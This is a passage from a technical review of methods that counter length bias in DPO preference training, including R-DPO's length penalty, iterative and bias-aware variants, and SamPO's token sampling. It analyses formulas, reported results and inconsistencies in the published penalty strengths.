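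R-DPO never pushes down a long response that won. Its pressure toward short answers comes entirely from pairs in which the shorter response won, which now count for more in the average over a batch, so the method needs many such pairs. At least 27,000 of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs are of this kind. If the longer response won every pair in a dataset, R-DPO could only slow the model in learning to prefer length, most of all on the pairs with the largest length gaps. If the two responses in every pair were equally long, R-DPO would be identical to DPO.

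The penalty also breaks the symmetry that keeps plain DPO neutral when labels are random. If each pair appears equally often in both orders, the average loss is now lowest where

$$\Delta = -\lambda\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)$$

R-DPO therefore trains the model to lower the longer response's implicit reward by λ for each extra token, which deliberately biases the model toward short answers.

### Lengths and win rates on HH-RLHF and TL;DR

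Park and colleagues tested the loss on Pythia 2.8B, an open model, in dialogue (HH-RLHF) and summarization (TL;DR). After supervised fine-tuning, they trained all the model's parameters for one epoch, with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and several penalty strengths. Each trained model answered 256 held-out prompts in at most 512 new tokens. GPT-4 then compared each answer with the chosen response in the dataset, with the two in random order to cancel the judge's position bias.

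The penalty controlled length. Answers were still slightly longer on average than the SFT model's, but the gap was much smaller than with plain DPO, and answer lengths no longer fell far outside the range of the training data.

The penalty's effect on quality depends on which runs one compares. At the same β, the penalized models had slightly higher win rates on HH-RLHF and slightly lower ones on TL;DR, but neither difference was statistically significant. This is a good result for R-DPO, because GPT-4, the judge, tends to prefer longer answers and the penalized models' answers were shorter. But with 256 answers, a win rate near 50% has a 90% interval of about five points either way, so a gain or loss of several points could have gone unnoticed.

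The abstract's figure of up to 20% comes from a different comparison. Plain DPO also produces shorter answers when β is large, and the penalized runs with small β matched the average length of the plain run at β = 0.5. At that length, the penalized models had significantly higher win rates, by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR, though the text doesn't specify whether these are percentage points. This shows that a length penalty is a better way to get short answers than a large β. It doesn't show that the penalty makes a model better than plain DPO at the same β, although the abstract could be read that way.

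Park and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Phi-2 on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1 and λ = 0.05. The results on MT-Bench, where a model answers a question and then a follow-up, were less impressive:

| Model | Tokens, first answer | Tokens, second answer | Mean tokens | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 258 | 247 | 252 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 292 | 260 | 276 | 6.48 |
| R-DPO | 295 | 243 | 269 | 6.50 |

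The penalty removed 29% of the added length, all of it from the second answers, while first answers became 3 tokens longer. DPO had added only 24 tokens, so these figures could easily change in a repeat run.

The sample answers in the appendix show differences in accuracy that a win rate doesn't capture. Park and colleagues picked cases in which GPT-4 judged that the R-DPO answer was better than the dataset's answer and that the DPO and SFT answers were not. One prompt asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The DPO answer rambles from driver's manuals to plastic packaging. The R-DPO answer is short and clear, but it says that renters need at least 2.5 years of driving experience, which appears to be made up. In another case, a woman writes about her husband of 17 years. The DPO summary calls him her boyfriend of two years, while the R-DPO summary is shorter and correctly calls him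 her husband.

### Why a larger β is not a substitute

Raising β shortens answers without any new term in the loss, so it is fair to ask what λ adds. The optimal policy gives the answer. Split the judge's reward into quality, $q$, and a liking for length of κ per token. Relative to the reference model, training then changes the log-odds of response $a$ against response $b$ by

$$\frac{q_a - q_b + (\kappa - \lambda)(|a| - |b|)}{\beta}$$

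Raising β scales down the whole reward, so the model learns less about quality as well as length. The penalty subtracts only from the length term. For example, suppose judges add κ = 0.002 units of reward per token. Response A is the same length as a baseline response but better by 0.2 units. Response B is only as good as the baseline but 100 tokens longer, so judges also value it 0.2 higher. At β = 0.05, plain DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of each over the baseline by about 55. Raising β to 0.5 cuts both factors to about 1.5. Keeping β at 0.05 and setting λ = 0.002 leaves A's factor at 55 and cuts B's to 1.

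Park and colleagues' measurements of KL divergence also suggest that length isn't just a side effect of moving away from the reference model. If it were, runs with equally long answers should have moved about equally far. But the penalized runs with small β had significantly higher KL divergence, as well as higher win rates, than the plain run at β = 0.5, though their answers were equally long on average. The extra divergence therefore can't come from extra tokens; the penalized models had changed more per token. Across all runs, length and KL divergence were only weakly correlated.

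Park and colleagues say they calculated the KL divergence as the expected reward over the 256 sampled answers. If they meant the implicit reward, which includes the factor β, the plotted number is β times the divergence. It would then understate the divergence of the runs at β = 0.05 by a factor of ten relative to those at β = 0.5. The small-β runs still had higher plotted values, so correcting for this would widen the gap.

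### Does the penalty prevent the early peak?

DPO often reaches its best win rate early and then stops improving. Park and colleagues suspected that this happens because the model quickly learns to write long answers, which GPT-4 rewards, and never learns the harder aspects of quality. To test this, they trained a model with a length penalty and compared it with the plain HH-RLHF run described in the previous section, whose win rate peaked within a tenth of an epoch. With the penalty, length increased little or not at all, the win rate rose steadily throughout, and the KL divergence grew slowly.

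This fits the hypothesis, but it compares only two runs. It also doesn't separate what the model learned from how the judge scored it. A plain DPO model may well keep improving after its early peak, with the improvement hidden because the judge has already rewarded its length. Length-controlled win rates at each checkpoint would have helped separate the two.

Later results from an overlapping team make the explanation less convincing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained the same size of Pythia model on TL;DR with and without the length penalty, and plotted win rate against KL divergence. Both curves rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference. The penalty changed the shape of the curve, but it did not prevent the decline and "might even exacerbate it". Over part of the KL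 range, the penalized model did worse than plain DPO, although its length-corrected win rates were higher. If length exploitation were the main cause of DPO's decline, removing the exploitation should have removed most of the decline. The two experiments used different datasets, so both results could be right, but R-DPO does not always improve steadily as it did on HH-RLHF.

### The reported penalty strengths

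Reproducing these experiments is harder than it should be, because the values of λ in the paper conflict:

| Result | λ on HH-RLHF | λ on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions of answer length | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Win rates | 0.005, 0.01 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| Plots of implicit reward | 0.005, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.05 |
| Progress during training | 0.1 | none |
| Sample answers | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The most likely explanation for TL;DR is a misplaced decimal point, with 0.02 and 0.05 as the true values. Park and colleagues write that the win rates use the same answers as the length distributions, for which they give λ as 0.05. The larger values would also be extreme. TL;DR summaries have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, so a 20-token difference within a pair is not unusual. A chosen summary that is 20 tokens longer starts with a pair weight of 0.27 at λ = 0.05, but about 0.00005 at λ = 0.5, where the model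 would ignore the pair. The 0.1 given for the training-progress run has the same problem and may be a misprint for 0.01. At 0.1, a chosen response 50 tokens longer than its partner gets a weight of 0.007, so the run would have learned almost entirely from pairs whose chosen response was shorter or similar in length. It is also unclear which version of GPT-4 was the judge, because the main text and the appendix name different ones.

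Even the smaller values are large compared with what the derivation implies. By the rough estimate in the previous section, judges' reward on HH-RLHF rises by about 0.05 for each standard deviation of length. A penalty of 0.01 per token subtracts 0.74 over the same length, about 15 times as much. A model trained to the optimum of that objective would write far shorter answers than the SFT model, yet the actual answers were slightly longer, so one epoch of training evidently stops well before the optimum. The derivation reliably gives the penalty's form and sign but is a poor guide to its size, which has to be found by experiment on the data at hand. Ferrara and colleagues, who took 0.02 as the published strength, had to reduce it to 0.005 on MultiPref.

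### Limits of the evidence

The main experiments all use one model size and two datasets of short texts, with mean lengths below 80 tokens, and Phi-2 is no larger than the Pythia model. Results may differ at other scales. In the scaling-laws paper, Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained much more of the implicit reward in a 1-billion-parameter model than in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion, so larger models may have less length exploitation for a penalty to remove. Park and colleagues note that they studied only the DPO loss and that related losses may behave differently.

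They also acknowledge a limitation that more experiments would not remove: R-DPO needs an explicit penalty function, so someone has to identify the bias in advance and write a program that measures it. Length is easy to measure by counting tokens, but a confident tone or a habit of flattering the user is much harder to quantify. A length penalty does not stop the model from learning either from the same preference pairs.

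## How strong the penalty should be: fixed, iterative and learned

R-DPO requires choosing a penalty strength λ, and published values range from 0.0005 to 0.05. A value that works on one dataset can ruin a model on another. This is because, as follows from the loss, the effect of λ depends on β, on the length gaps within pairs and on how strongly the judges favor long responses.

### What λ does to the odds

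At the optimum, each extra token multiplies a response's odds by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, relative to plain DPO on the same preferences. Only the ratio of λ to β matters here, so halving β has the same effect on this factor as doubling λ. At β = 0.1, the strengths that Park and colleagues and Ferrara and colleagues tried give these factors:

| λ | Dataset | Odds factor for 1 extra token | For 50 extra tokens |
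|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | HH-RLHF, MultiPref | 0.951 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | HH-RLHF | 0.905 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | MultiPref | 0.819 | 0.00005 |
| 0.05 | TL;DR, UltraFeedback | 0.607 | 10⁻¹¹ |

These are very strong penalties. Response lengths in HH-RLHF have a standard deviation close to their mean, as in an exponential distribution. If a model's answers to a prompt followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 78 tokens, a factor of 0.905 per token would cut the mean to 9 tokens. Real runs stop well before the optimum, so λ/β shows only where a very long run would end up. The outcome of a typical run depends more on the weights that pairs get early in training.

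### When the penalty outweighs the labels

At the first step every margin is zero, so a pair whose responses differ by $g$ tokens has weight $\sigma(-\lambda g)$ if the longer response won and $\sigma(\lambda g)$ if the shorter one did. The second weight is $e^{\lambda g}$ times the first, and neither depends on β. At λ = 0.01 and a gap of 50 tokens, the weights are 0.38 and 0.62, so both kinds of pair still affect training. At λ = 0.02 and a gap of 300 tokens, they are 0.002 and 0.998, so the loss in effect discards pairs in which the longer response won.

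It takes much less than that to reverse the judges' preference. Suppose the longer response wins a share $p$ of the judgments on pairs with gap $g$. Averaged over those judgments, the net weight in favor of the longer response is

$$p\,\sigma(-\lambda g) - (1-p)\,\sigma(\lambda g) = p - \sigma(\lambda g)$$

In plain DPO this is $p - \tfrac12$, which is positive whenever most judges prefer the longer response. The penalty cancels their preference exactly when $\lambda g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Pairs with a larger gap push the model toward shorter answers, even though most judges chose the longer one. Further training doesn't undo this, because the average loss is lowest when the longer response's implicit reward exceeds the shorter one's by $\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \lambda g$.

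As the gap grows, the net weight approaches $-(1-p)$, and only the minority of judgments that favored the shorter response influence training. Training on such pairs alone can badly damage the model, as it did when Lu and colleagues ran DPO on the short subset of UltraFeedback.

### The collapse at λ = 0.02

Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar failure on MultiPref. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with R-DPO at λ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, for 1,000 steps of 32 judgments each. Answers shrank from the reference model's 295 tokens to 138, and a reward model scored them below the reference model's answers. This was a single run, but repeated runs usually differ by only a few tokens.

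They also checked the model's implicit reward on held-out pairs in which one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The reward matched the annotators' preference only 29% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the model preferred the shorter response two-thirds of the time. That is probably an understatement, because the longer response won about 73% of such judgments, so a model that always preferred the shorter one would match the annotators 27% of the time.

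The formula above predicts this reversal. With $p$ = 0.73, the net weight in favor of the longer response at the first step is:

| Length gap (tokens) | Plain DPO | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.23 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| 100 | +0.23 | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| 200 | +0.23 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 400 | +0.23 | −0.15 | −0.27 |

At λ = 0.02, the penalty cancels the annotators' preference at a length gap of 50 tokens. A response 1.5 times as long as a 200-token partner is 100 tokens longer, so most pairs with a clear length difference trained the model to write less. At λ = 0.005, the penalty cancels the preference at a gap of about 200 tokens, and the model did not collapse.

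The λ value of 0.02 came from Park and colleagues, who used it for TL;DR summaries, which are much shorter than MultiPref answers. At this value, the length term is 0.3 for two summaries that differ by 15 tokens, but 3 for two MultiPref answers that differ by 150 tokens. For a new dataset, λ should therefore be rescaled so that λ times a typical length gap stays the same.

No single λ fits MultiPref well, though, because the penalty grows in proportion to the length gap, while the annotators' preference for longer responses increases only slightly. The log-odds of the longer response winning were 0.91 when it had at least 1.25 times as many words, 0.99 at 1.5 times, 1.04 at twice and 1.05 at three times. A λ that is right for a 100-token gap is therefore about four times too strong for a 400-token gap.

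Park and colleagues' result for Phi-2 on UltraFeedback doesn't fit this account. They report λ = 0.05 on a dataset where the longer response wins at most 56% of pairs and the break-even gap would be only about 5 tokens. Answers should have become much shorter, but the penalty barely changed their length. That run had about half as many optimizer steps as the one on MultiPref, which doesn't seem enough to explain the difference. They may have actually used a smaller λ, since the paper gives conflicting values elsewhere, but this is a guess.

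### Penalizing over several rounds

A fixed dataset has no pairs that could correct a model once its answers grow longer than anything in the data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, dealt with this by collecting new pairs as training went on. (Jie Liu led this work; the Liu behind LD-DPO is Wei Liu.) In each round of their method, iLR-DPO, the current model writes two answers to every prompt and a reward model picks the better one. The next model trains on these pairs, with the current model $\pi_i$ as its starting point and its reference:

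$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_i(y_l \mid x)} + \lambda\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\right)\right]$$

This is the R-DPO loss with a reference model that changes every round, which makes length harder to control. If every round reached its optimum under the same reward, $K$ rounds would multiply the first model's probabilities by $e^{K(r-\lambda|y|)/\beta}$, up to normalization, just as a single run with β divided by $K$ would. Any length bias in the reward therefore compounds from round to round, as does the penalty.

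Liu, Zhou and colleagues started from openchat-3.5-0106, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with prompts from the Nectar dataset and a 34-billion-parameter reward model. The first round used the two top-ranked responses already in Nectar and had no length penalty, because the base model wrote less than the roughly 2,000 characters typical of top models on AlpacaEval 2. The next two rounds used λ = 0.02. They chose β separately for each round from 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, by grid search on the version without a penalty. They don't report the values they chose, so $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$ could be from 0.14 to 0.82 per token.

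| Model | Length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,376 | 17.7% | 12.4% |
| Round 1 (no penalty) | 2,058 | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Round 2 | 1,938 | 42.1% | 41.7% |
| Round 3 | 2,045 | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| Round 3, never penalized | about 5,600 | 45.5% | 57.6% |

Without a penalty, answers nearly tripled in length between the first and third rounds. With it, they stayed the same. That amounts to 84% of the length added since the base model, and all of the length added since round 1. (The text puts the unpenalized model's length-controlled win rate at 12%. It probably means 12 points below the raw rate, which matches the table of results.)

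The penalized model also beat the unpenalized one on MT-Bench (7.02 against 6.41) and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries (20.7% against 18.1%). However, the model trained on the Nectar pairs alone scored 22.1% on Arena-Hard, so the extra rounds didn't help there. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 73.7% after round 1 to 65.8% after round 3. Shorter reasoning might be the cause, but the unpenalized model has no GSM8K score for comparison.

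The same λ of 0.02 that wrecked the MultiPref model worked well here. The unpenalized model's answers grew longer, which suggests that the reward model strongly favored long answers. That would raise the break-even gap. If the reward model chose the longer answer 90% of the time, the break-even gap would be 110 tokens rather than 50. Fresh pairs may also reduce the harm from a high λ, since a model that starts to write shorter answers will probably produce pairs with smaller length gaps, on which the penalty has less effect. Liu and colleagues tested only one λ and published no length gaps, so neither explanation is certain.

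### A penalty combined with two other corrections

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO Alignment*, add the length penalty to a loss that also tackles wrong labels and over-optimization, the tendency to exploit errors in the learned reward. They call the method DPO-COV, after the three problems. Their symbols clash with the ones used here (their λ is the noise coefficient and their ω the length penalty), so write μ for the noise coefficient and keep λ for length. With $M = \Delta + \lambda(|y_w|-|y_l|)$, the loss for a fixed dataset is

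$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma(M+\xi) + \mu\,\xi - \beta\eta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\Big], \qquad \xi = \max\!\Big(0,\ \log\!\big(\tfrac1\mu-1\big) - M\Big)$$

for μ below 1, and ξ = 0 otherwise. The term ξ estimates how far noise has distorted a pair's label. Its formula looks complicated but has a simple effect, which is to cap the pair weight at μ:

$$\text{pair weight} = \min\big(\sigma(-M),\ \mu\big)$$

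The cap limits the influence of the pairs that plain DPO weights most, which are also the most likely to have wrong labels. It would also limit saturation, because no pair with a short winner could get a weight above μ.

The η term raises the probability of chosen responses to keep the model close to text the data cover. A version for data collected during training flips the term's sign so that the model explores more.

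Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data and few enough wrong labels, the trained model comes close to maximizing expected reward minus λ per token minus the KL penalty. The proof takes λ as given, so it doesn't help in choosing λ. It also requires μ to be at least 0.5, but the experiments with the noise term alone used 0.1.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with about 7,000 preference pairs, β = 0.05 and λ = 0.0005, the weakest penalty in this literature. They chose the coefficients by grid search on held-out preferences. The full method used μ = 0.7 and η = 0.0005. The win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, and the lengths come from the clean fixed dataset:

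| Method | Length | Win rate, fixed data | Win rate, 25% of labels flipped | Win rate, data collected in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 747 | 4.92% | 4.92% | 4.92% |
| DPO | 709 | 6.29% | 6.03% | 6.58% |
| Length penalty only | 706 | 7.30% | 6.38% | 6.19% |
| Noise term only | 671 | 7.04% | 6.80% | 7.03% |
| All three terms | 700 | 7.61% | 6.50% | 7.87% |

This is not much of a test of the length penalty, because DPO made answers shorter than the reference model's and there was no added length to remove. The penalty changed the average length by 3. A small change is expected with such a small λ, since a pair with a 150-token gap starts with a weight of 0.48 or 0.52 instead of 0.5. The η term is even weaker. At the start of training, its push on the chosen response is a thousandth of DPO's.

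The penalty alone raised the win rate by a point on the fixed dataset and lowered it by 0.4 points on data collected during training, as in iLR-DPO. Chen and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and differences this small on 805 instructions could be noise.

### Learning the strength from the votes

Ferrara and colleagues treat the length term as a bias in the judges and estimate its size while training the model. Their method, BA-DPO, has the loss

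$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BA-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\Delta + b_k(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $b_k$ is the bias of annotator $k$ (θ in the paper), and δ marks whether the chosen or rejected response has the attribute in question. For length, δ is 1 if a response has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner, and 0 otherwise. On MultiPref, 58.7% of judgments involve a long response in this sense. The rest get the ordinary DPO loss. These ordinary pairs are necessary, because they let the model learn about quality without a large difference in length. Counting every longer response as "long" would leave almost none of them.

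The bias is in log-odds, not log-odds per token, so it can't saturate as the length gap grows. With $b$ = 0.8, a pair starts with a weight of 0.31 if the longer response won and 0.69 if it lost, whether the gap is 100 tokens or 1,000. R-DPO at λ = 0.005 gives these weights only at a gap of 160 tokens. A flat correction also suits these annotators better, since their preference for the longer response hardly grows with the gap.

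In the pooled version, all annotators share one $b$, which starts at zero and has its own, much higher learning rate. It rises while long responses win more often than the model and $b$ together predict, and it settles when the predicted and actual win rates match. If the model's margins all stayed at zero, $b$ would reach 0.99, the log-odds with which long responses win in the data. This offline estimate counts every excess win of a long response as bias. In the runs, the model's margins accounted for some of those wins, so $b$ settled lower, at 0.77–0.81 for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.69–0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.61–0.66 for Mistral-7B.

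BA-DPO removed only about half of DPO's added length, perhaps partly because $b$ stopped short of 0.99. At β = 0.1, a remaining reward of 0.2 for long responses would still multiply their odds by about 7 at the optimum. The threshold probably contributed too. The log-odds and pair counts at the 1.25 and 1.5 thresholds imply that the longer response won about 65% of judgments when the word ratio was between those values. BA-DPO doesn't correct these pairs, so the model can learn to prefer length from them.

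The per-annotator version gives each of MultiPref's 227 annotators a separate $b_k$. With nothing else shared, the average bias reached only 0.42, and the model kept most of the added length. Assigning the votes to random annotators gave almost the same result, so the problem doesn't depend on which annotator cast which vote. Each $b_k$ gets updates only from its own annotator's votes, so under plain gradient descent the average moves 227 times more slowly than a single shared $b$. Ferrara and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, for which they estimate a factor of about 3.5. Writing $b_k$ as a shared mean plus a personal deviation fixes this slowdown, and the resulting model is about as good as the pooled one. It can't be much better, because the model's input doesn't include who will judge the answer. The deviations are useful mainly for identifying which annotators are biased.

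### What the labels cannot settle

Estimating the bias from the votes seems to make the choice of λ unnecessary. Ferrara and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Consider two responses of equal quality, one of them long. Annotator A prefers the long one with log-odds of 1.2 and annotator B with log-odds of 0.6. If $a$ is the reward that the model gives to length, the votes require

$$a + b_A = 1.2, \qquad a + b_B = 0.6$$

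The votes fit equally well if length is worth nothing and annotators A and B have biases of 1.2 and 0.6, or if length is worth 0.6 and only A is biased, by 0.6. Any other value of $a$ fits just as well, so only the difference of 0.6 between the annotators' biases is certain.

The theorem extends this to a whole dataset. For any constant $c$, adding $c$ to the reward of every long response and subtracting $c$ from every annotator's bias leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The only other changes that leave these probabilities unchanged are reward shifts that are equal for both responses in a pair, which don't affect the plain DPO loss either. In the proof, all best fits must predict the same probabilities because the loss is strictly convex in those predictions. The biases of two annotators who judged the same long-short pair must therefore shift by the same amount. If shared pairs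 connect all the annotators, directly or through others, the shift is the same for everyone.

More votes from the same annotators would not determine the missing constant, since they would only add equations of the same kind. The constant strongly affects the model. At β = 0.1, moving 0.6 from bias to reward multiplies the odds of a long response by $e^6$, or about 400.

In practice, the training procedure determines the constant. The model starts at the reference with $b$ = 0, and $b$ changes quickly, so it absorbs most of the shared preference before the model does. The result depends somewhat on these settings. When Ferrara and colleagues started $b$ at 0.99 instead of zero, it ended at 0.84 rather than 0.77–0.81. They call the resulting models indistinguishable, although answers averaged 330 tokens in the one run with the higher start and 339 with the start at zero.

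The learning rate can matter more. In a separate test, simulated annotators preferred answers signed with certain kinds of names. Quadrupling the model's learning rate left the learned bias almost unchanged, but BA-DPO then removed only 72% of the bias toward women's names, down from 93%, because the model had learned part of the preference before $b$ could absorb it.

A developer could instead choose the constant to reach a target. A 50% rate is an obvious target for names, but there is no equally obvious one for length. Ferrara and colleagues therefore use the reference model's behavior as the zero point, which keeps any length tendencies that model already had. They also suggest collecting a small set of votes from annotators known to be unbiased. With $b_k$ fixed at zero for those annotators, their votes would show how much length is really worth, but someone would first have to establish,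 without using those votes, that the annotators have no bias toward length.

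## Rewards from equal numbers of tokens: SamPO and averaging

R-DPO and related methods add a length term, with a chosen or learned strength, to the margin. SamPO (Lu et al., 2024) has no such term. It computes both rewards from equal numbers of tokens to counter the extra influence that long responses have on early DPO updates. Averaging the log-ratios instead of summing them is simpler and does nearly the same thing, and several recent projects train with an averaged loss.

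### How SamPO computes the margin

For each pair, SamPO takes these steps:

1. Count the tokens in both responses. The smaller count is the shared length, $m$.
2. Keep every token of the shorter response and draw $m$ token positions at random from the longer one.
3. For each kept token, subtract its log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the trained model.
4. Sum these log-ratios for each response, take the difference, and multiply by β.

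Write $\rho_t(y)$ for the log-ratio of token $t$ in response $y$, and $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the two sets of kept positions. The margin is then

$$\Delta_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta\Big(\sum_{t \in S_w} \rho_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \in S_l} \rho_t(y_l)\Big), \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = m$$

It replaces Δ in the DPO loss, and nothing else changes. Each token's probability still depends on all the text before it, including unsampled tokens, so both models have to process the full responses and the method saves no compute.

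Lu and colleagues' formula doesn't specify whether SamPO can draw the same position twice. If it can, $m$ draws from an $m$-token response would miss about 37% of its tokens, and SamPO would differ from DPO even on pairs of equal length. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) independently tested SamPO in *Style-Debiased DPO*. They describe it as drawing an equal number of token positions at random from both responses, which doesn't settle the question either. The steps above assume that no position is drawn twice.

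The formula more clearly requires the two models to use the same positions, because it divides their probabilities for the same token. Drawing positions separately for each model would ruin the method by adding too much noise. If token log-probabilities have a standard deviation of about 1 and each model's sum used its own 150 tokens out of 300, separate draws would add noise of about 12 to a log-ratio that might be only 3.

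### The expected margin and the noise

Each position in a longer response of $n$ tokens has a probability of $m/n$ of being in the draw. The expected sum is therefore $m/n$ times the full sum, or $m$ times the response's mean log-ratio, $\bar\rho$. For the shorter response the sum is exactly $m\bar\rho$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{\text{SamPO}}] = \beta\, m\, \big(\bar\rho(y_w) - \bar\rho(y_l)\big)$$

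So SamPO amounts to averaging over tokens, with a scale that depends on the pair, plus sampling noise.

In the earlier example, the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 150, and β = 0.1. If every token has become 2% more probable, DPO's margin is 0.3, or −0.3 with the lengths swapped, while SamPO's expected margin is zero in both cases. If chosen tokens have become 2% more probable and rejected tokens 2% less probable, SamPO's expected margin is 0.6 and DPO's margin is 0.9, whichever response is longer.

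The gradient changes in the same way. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO and several variants as ways of weighting tokens. DPO gives every token a weight of 1, so a response's total weight equals its length. In SamPO the total is $m$ for both responses. Swapping the labels at the first step still reverses the expected update, so SamPO, like DPO, has no built-in drift toward long or short answers when labels are random.

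The noise comes only from the longer response. If the log-ratios of its tokens have variance $v$, the variance of the margin is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\Delta_{\text{SamPO}}] = \beta^2\, m\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right) v$$

The draw adds no noise to the margin when the two responses are equally long, or at the first training step, when every log-ratio is zero. The gradient is noisy even at that step, because the draw decides which tokens the model learns from. For a given length of the longer response, the noise in the margin is greatest when the shorter response is half as long. In the example, if the token log-ratios had a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin would have a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with its expected value of 0.6.

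That is tolerable if the difference in quality is spread over many tokens. It is worse if a single token, such as the wrong number in a calculation, makes the longer response bad. When one response is three times as long as the other, each draw leaves out that token two times out of three, and the token is left out in all three epochs of training 30% of the time. Averaging would always include the token, at a third of the weight it has when drawn.

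The token that ends a response can matter a lot. Yamamoto and Kawahara had to leave it out of the sums in their own method, which reverses the labels of some pairs, because the model otherwise repeated itself endlessly.

### Averaging, with and without rescaling

Plain averaging divides each response's summed log-ratio by its token count:

$$\Delta_{\text{avg}} = \beta\,\big(\bar\rho(y_w) - \bar\rho(y_l)\big)$$

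These margins are far smaller than DPO's at the same β. Lu and colleagues therefore tested a rescaled version, DPO-SANorm, which multiplies $\bar\rho(y_w) - \bar\rho(y_l)$ by the average length of the two responses. SamPO in effect multiplies it by the length of the shorter response. The table gives each method's factor for three pairs of lengths.

| Method | 200 and 200 tokens | 300 and 150 tokens | 450 and 50 tokens |
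|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | β | β | β |
| DPO-SANorm | 200β | 225β | 250β |
| SamPO, expected | 200β | 150β | 50β |

DPO-SANorm and SamPO are both identical to DPO when the two answers are the same length. They differ most from each other on pairs with a large length gap, which have much less influence under SamPO. That may be sensible, since a 50-token answer and a 450-token answer are hard to compare token by token, but Lu and colleagues don't give this as a reason for sampling.

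Because SamPO's scale depends on the pair, it can't fit every set of Bradley-Terry preferences exactly, whereas DPO and plain averaging can. Suppose response A has 50 tokens and responses B and C have 300 each. To match Bradley-Terry rewards in the pairs A–B and A–C, the mean log-ratios of B and C must differ by their reward gap divided by 50β. But to match the pair B–C, they must differ by the same gap divided by 300β. Both can hold only if B and C have equal rewards.

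### Does averaging lose useful information?

Lu and colleagues prefer sampling to averaging, arguing that averaging removes the variance among tokens. But DPO's sum doesn't keep this variance either. Two responses of the same length with the same total log-ratio get the same implicit reward, however unevenly the changes are spread over their tokens. SamPO's expected margin doesn't depend on how the changes are spread either.

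What sampling adds is noise that grows with the variance. The logistic loss is convex, so noise in the margin raises the expected loss by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}[\Delta]$$

This mildly penalizes uneven token log-ratios in the longer response, so it doesn't really preserve the variance. In the example, it adds about 0.003 to a loss of 0.44.

The empirical evidence for sampling comes from an ablation with Tulu2-13B-SFT, trained on UltraFeedback for three epochs at β = 0.1. Accuracy is averaged over the same five benchmarks as in the experiment with long and short subsets, and win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

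| Method | Tokens | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 9.99% | 5.09% | 49.69 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.02% | 10.66% | 52.80 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.60% | 11.77% | 52.99 |
| DPO-SANorm | 283 | 14.53% | 9.21% | 52.40 |
| SamPO with top-K tokens | 341 | 14.34% | 10.65% | 52.25 |

SamPO beats DPO-SANorm by three points in length-controlled win rate, but DPO-SANorm shortened answers much more, removing 81% of the added length compared with SamPO's 30%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because DPO-SANorm both replaces sampling with averaging and multiplies by a larger length. When one response is twice as long as the other, that length is 1.5 times the one SamPO uses. A fair test of sampling would compare SamPO with averaging multiplied by the shorter length, which this ablation doesn't include.

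*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) adds SamPO's sampling to SimPO, a method that already averages over tokens. The average of a random subset of tokens has the same expected value as the full average, so if the combined method averages the sampled tokens, the sampling should only add noise. The results barely changed, with the average length on AlpacaEval 2 going from 1,777 to 1,789 and the length-controlled win rate from 20.0% to 19.6%. In DPO, which sums over tokens, so its rewards depend on length, the same sampling cut the average length from 1,569 to 1,319 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 22.4%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the equal token counts, and I expect averaging at a suitable scale to do about as well as sampling.

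The top-K version replaces the random draw with the $m$ tokens that have the largest log-ratios. This brings back a bias toward long responses, because only the longer response has its lowest values dropped. If token log-ratios follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top 150 of 300 average 0.08 above the mean, which adds 1.2 to the longer response's reward at β = 0.1. The length-controlled win rate fell slightly below DPO's, as this bias might suggest. But the answers were about as short as SamPO's, which the bias doesn't explain. Each result comes from a single run.

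### Seeds, β and training time

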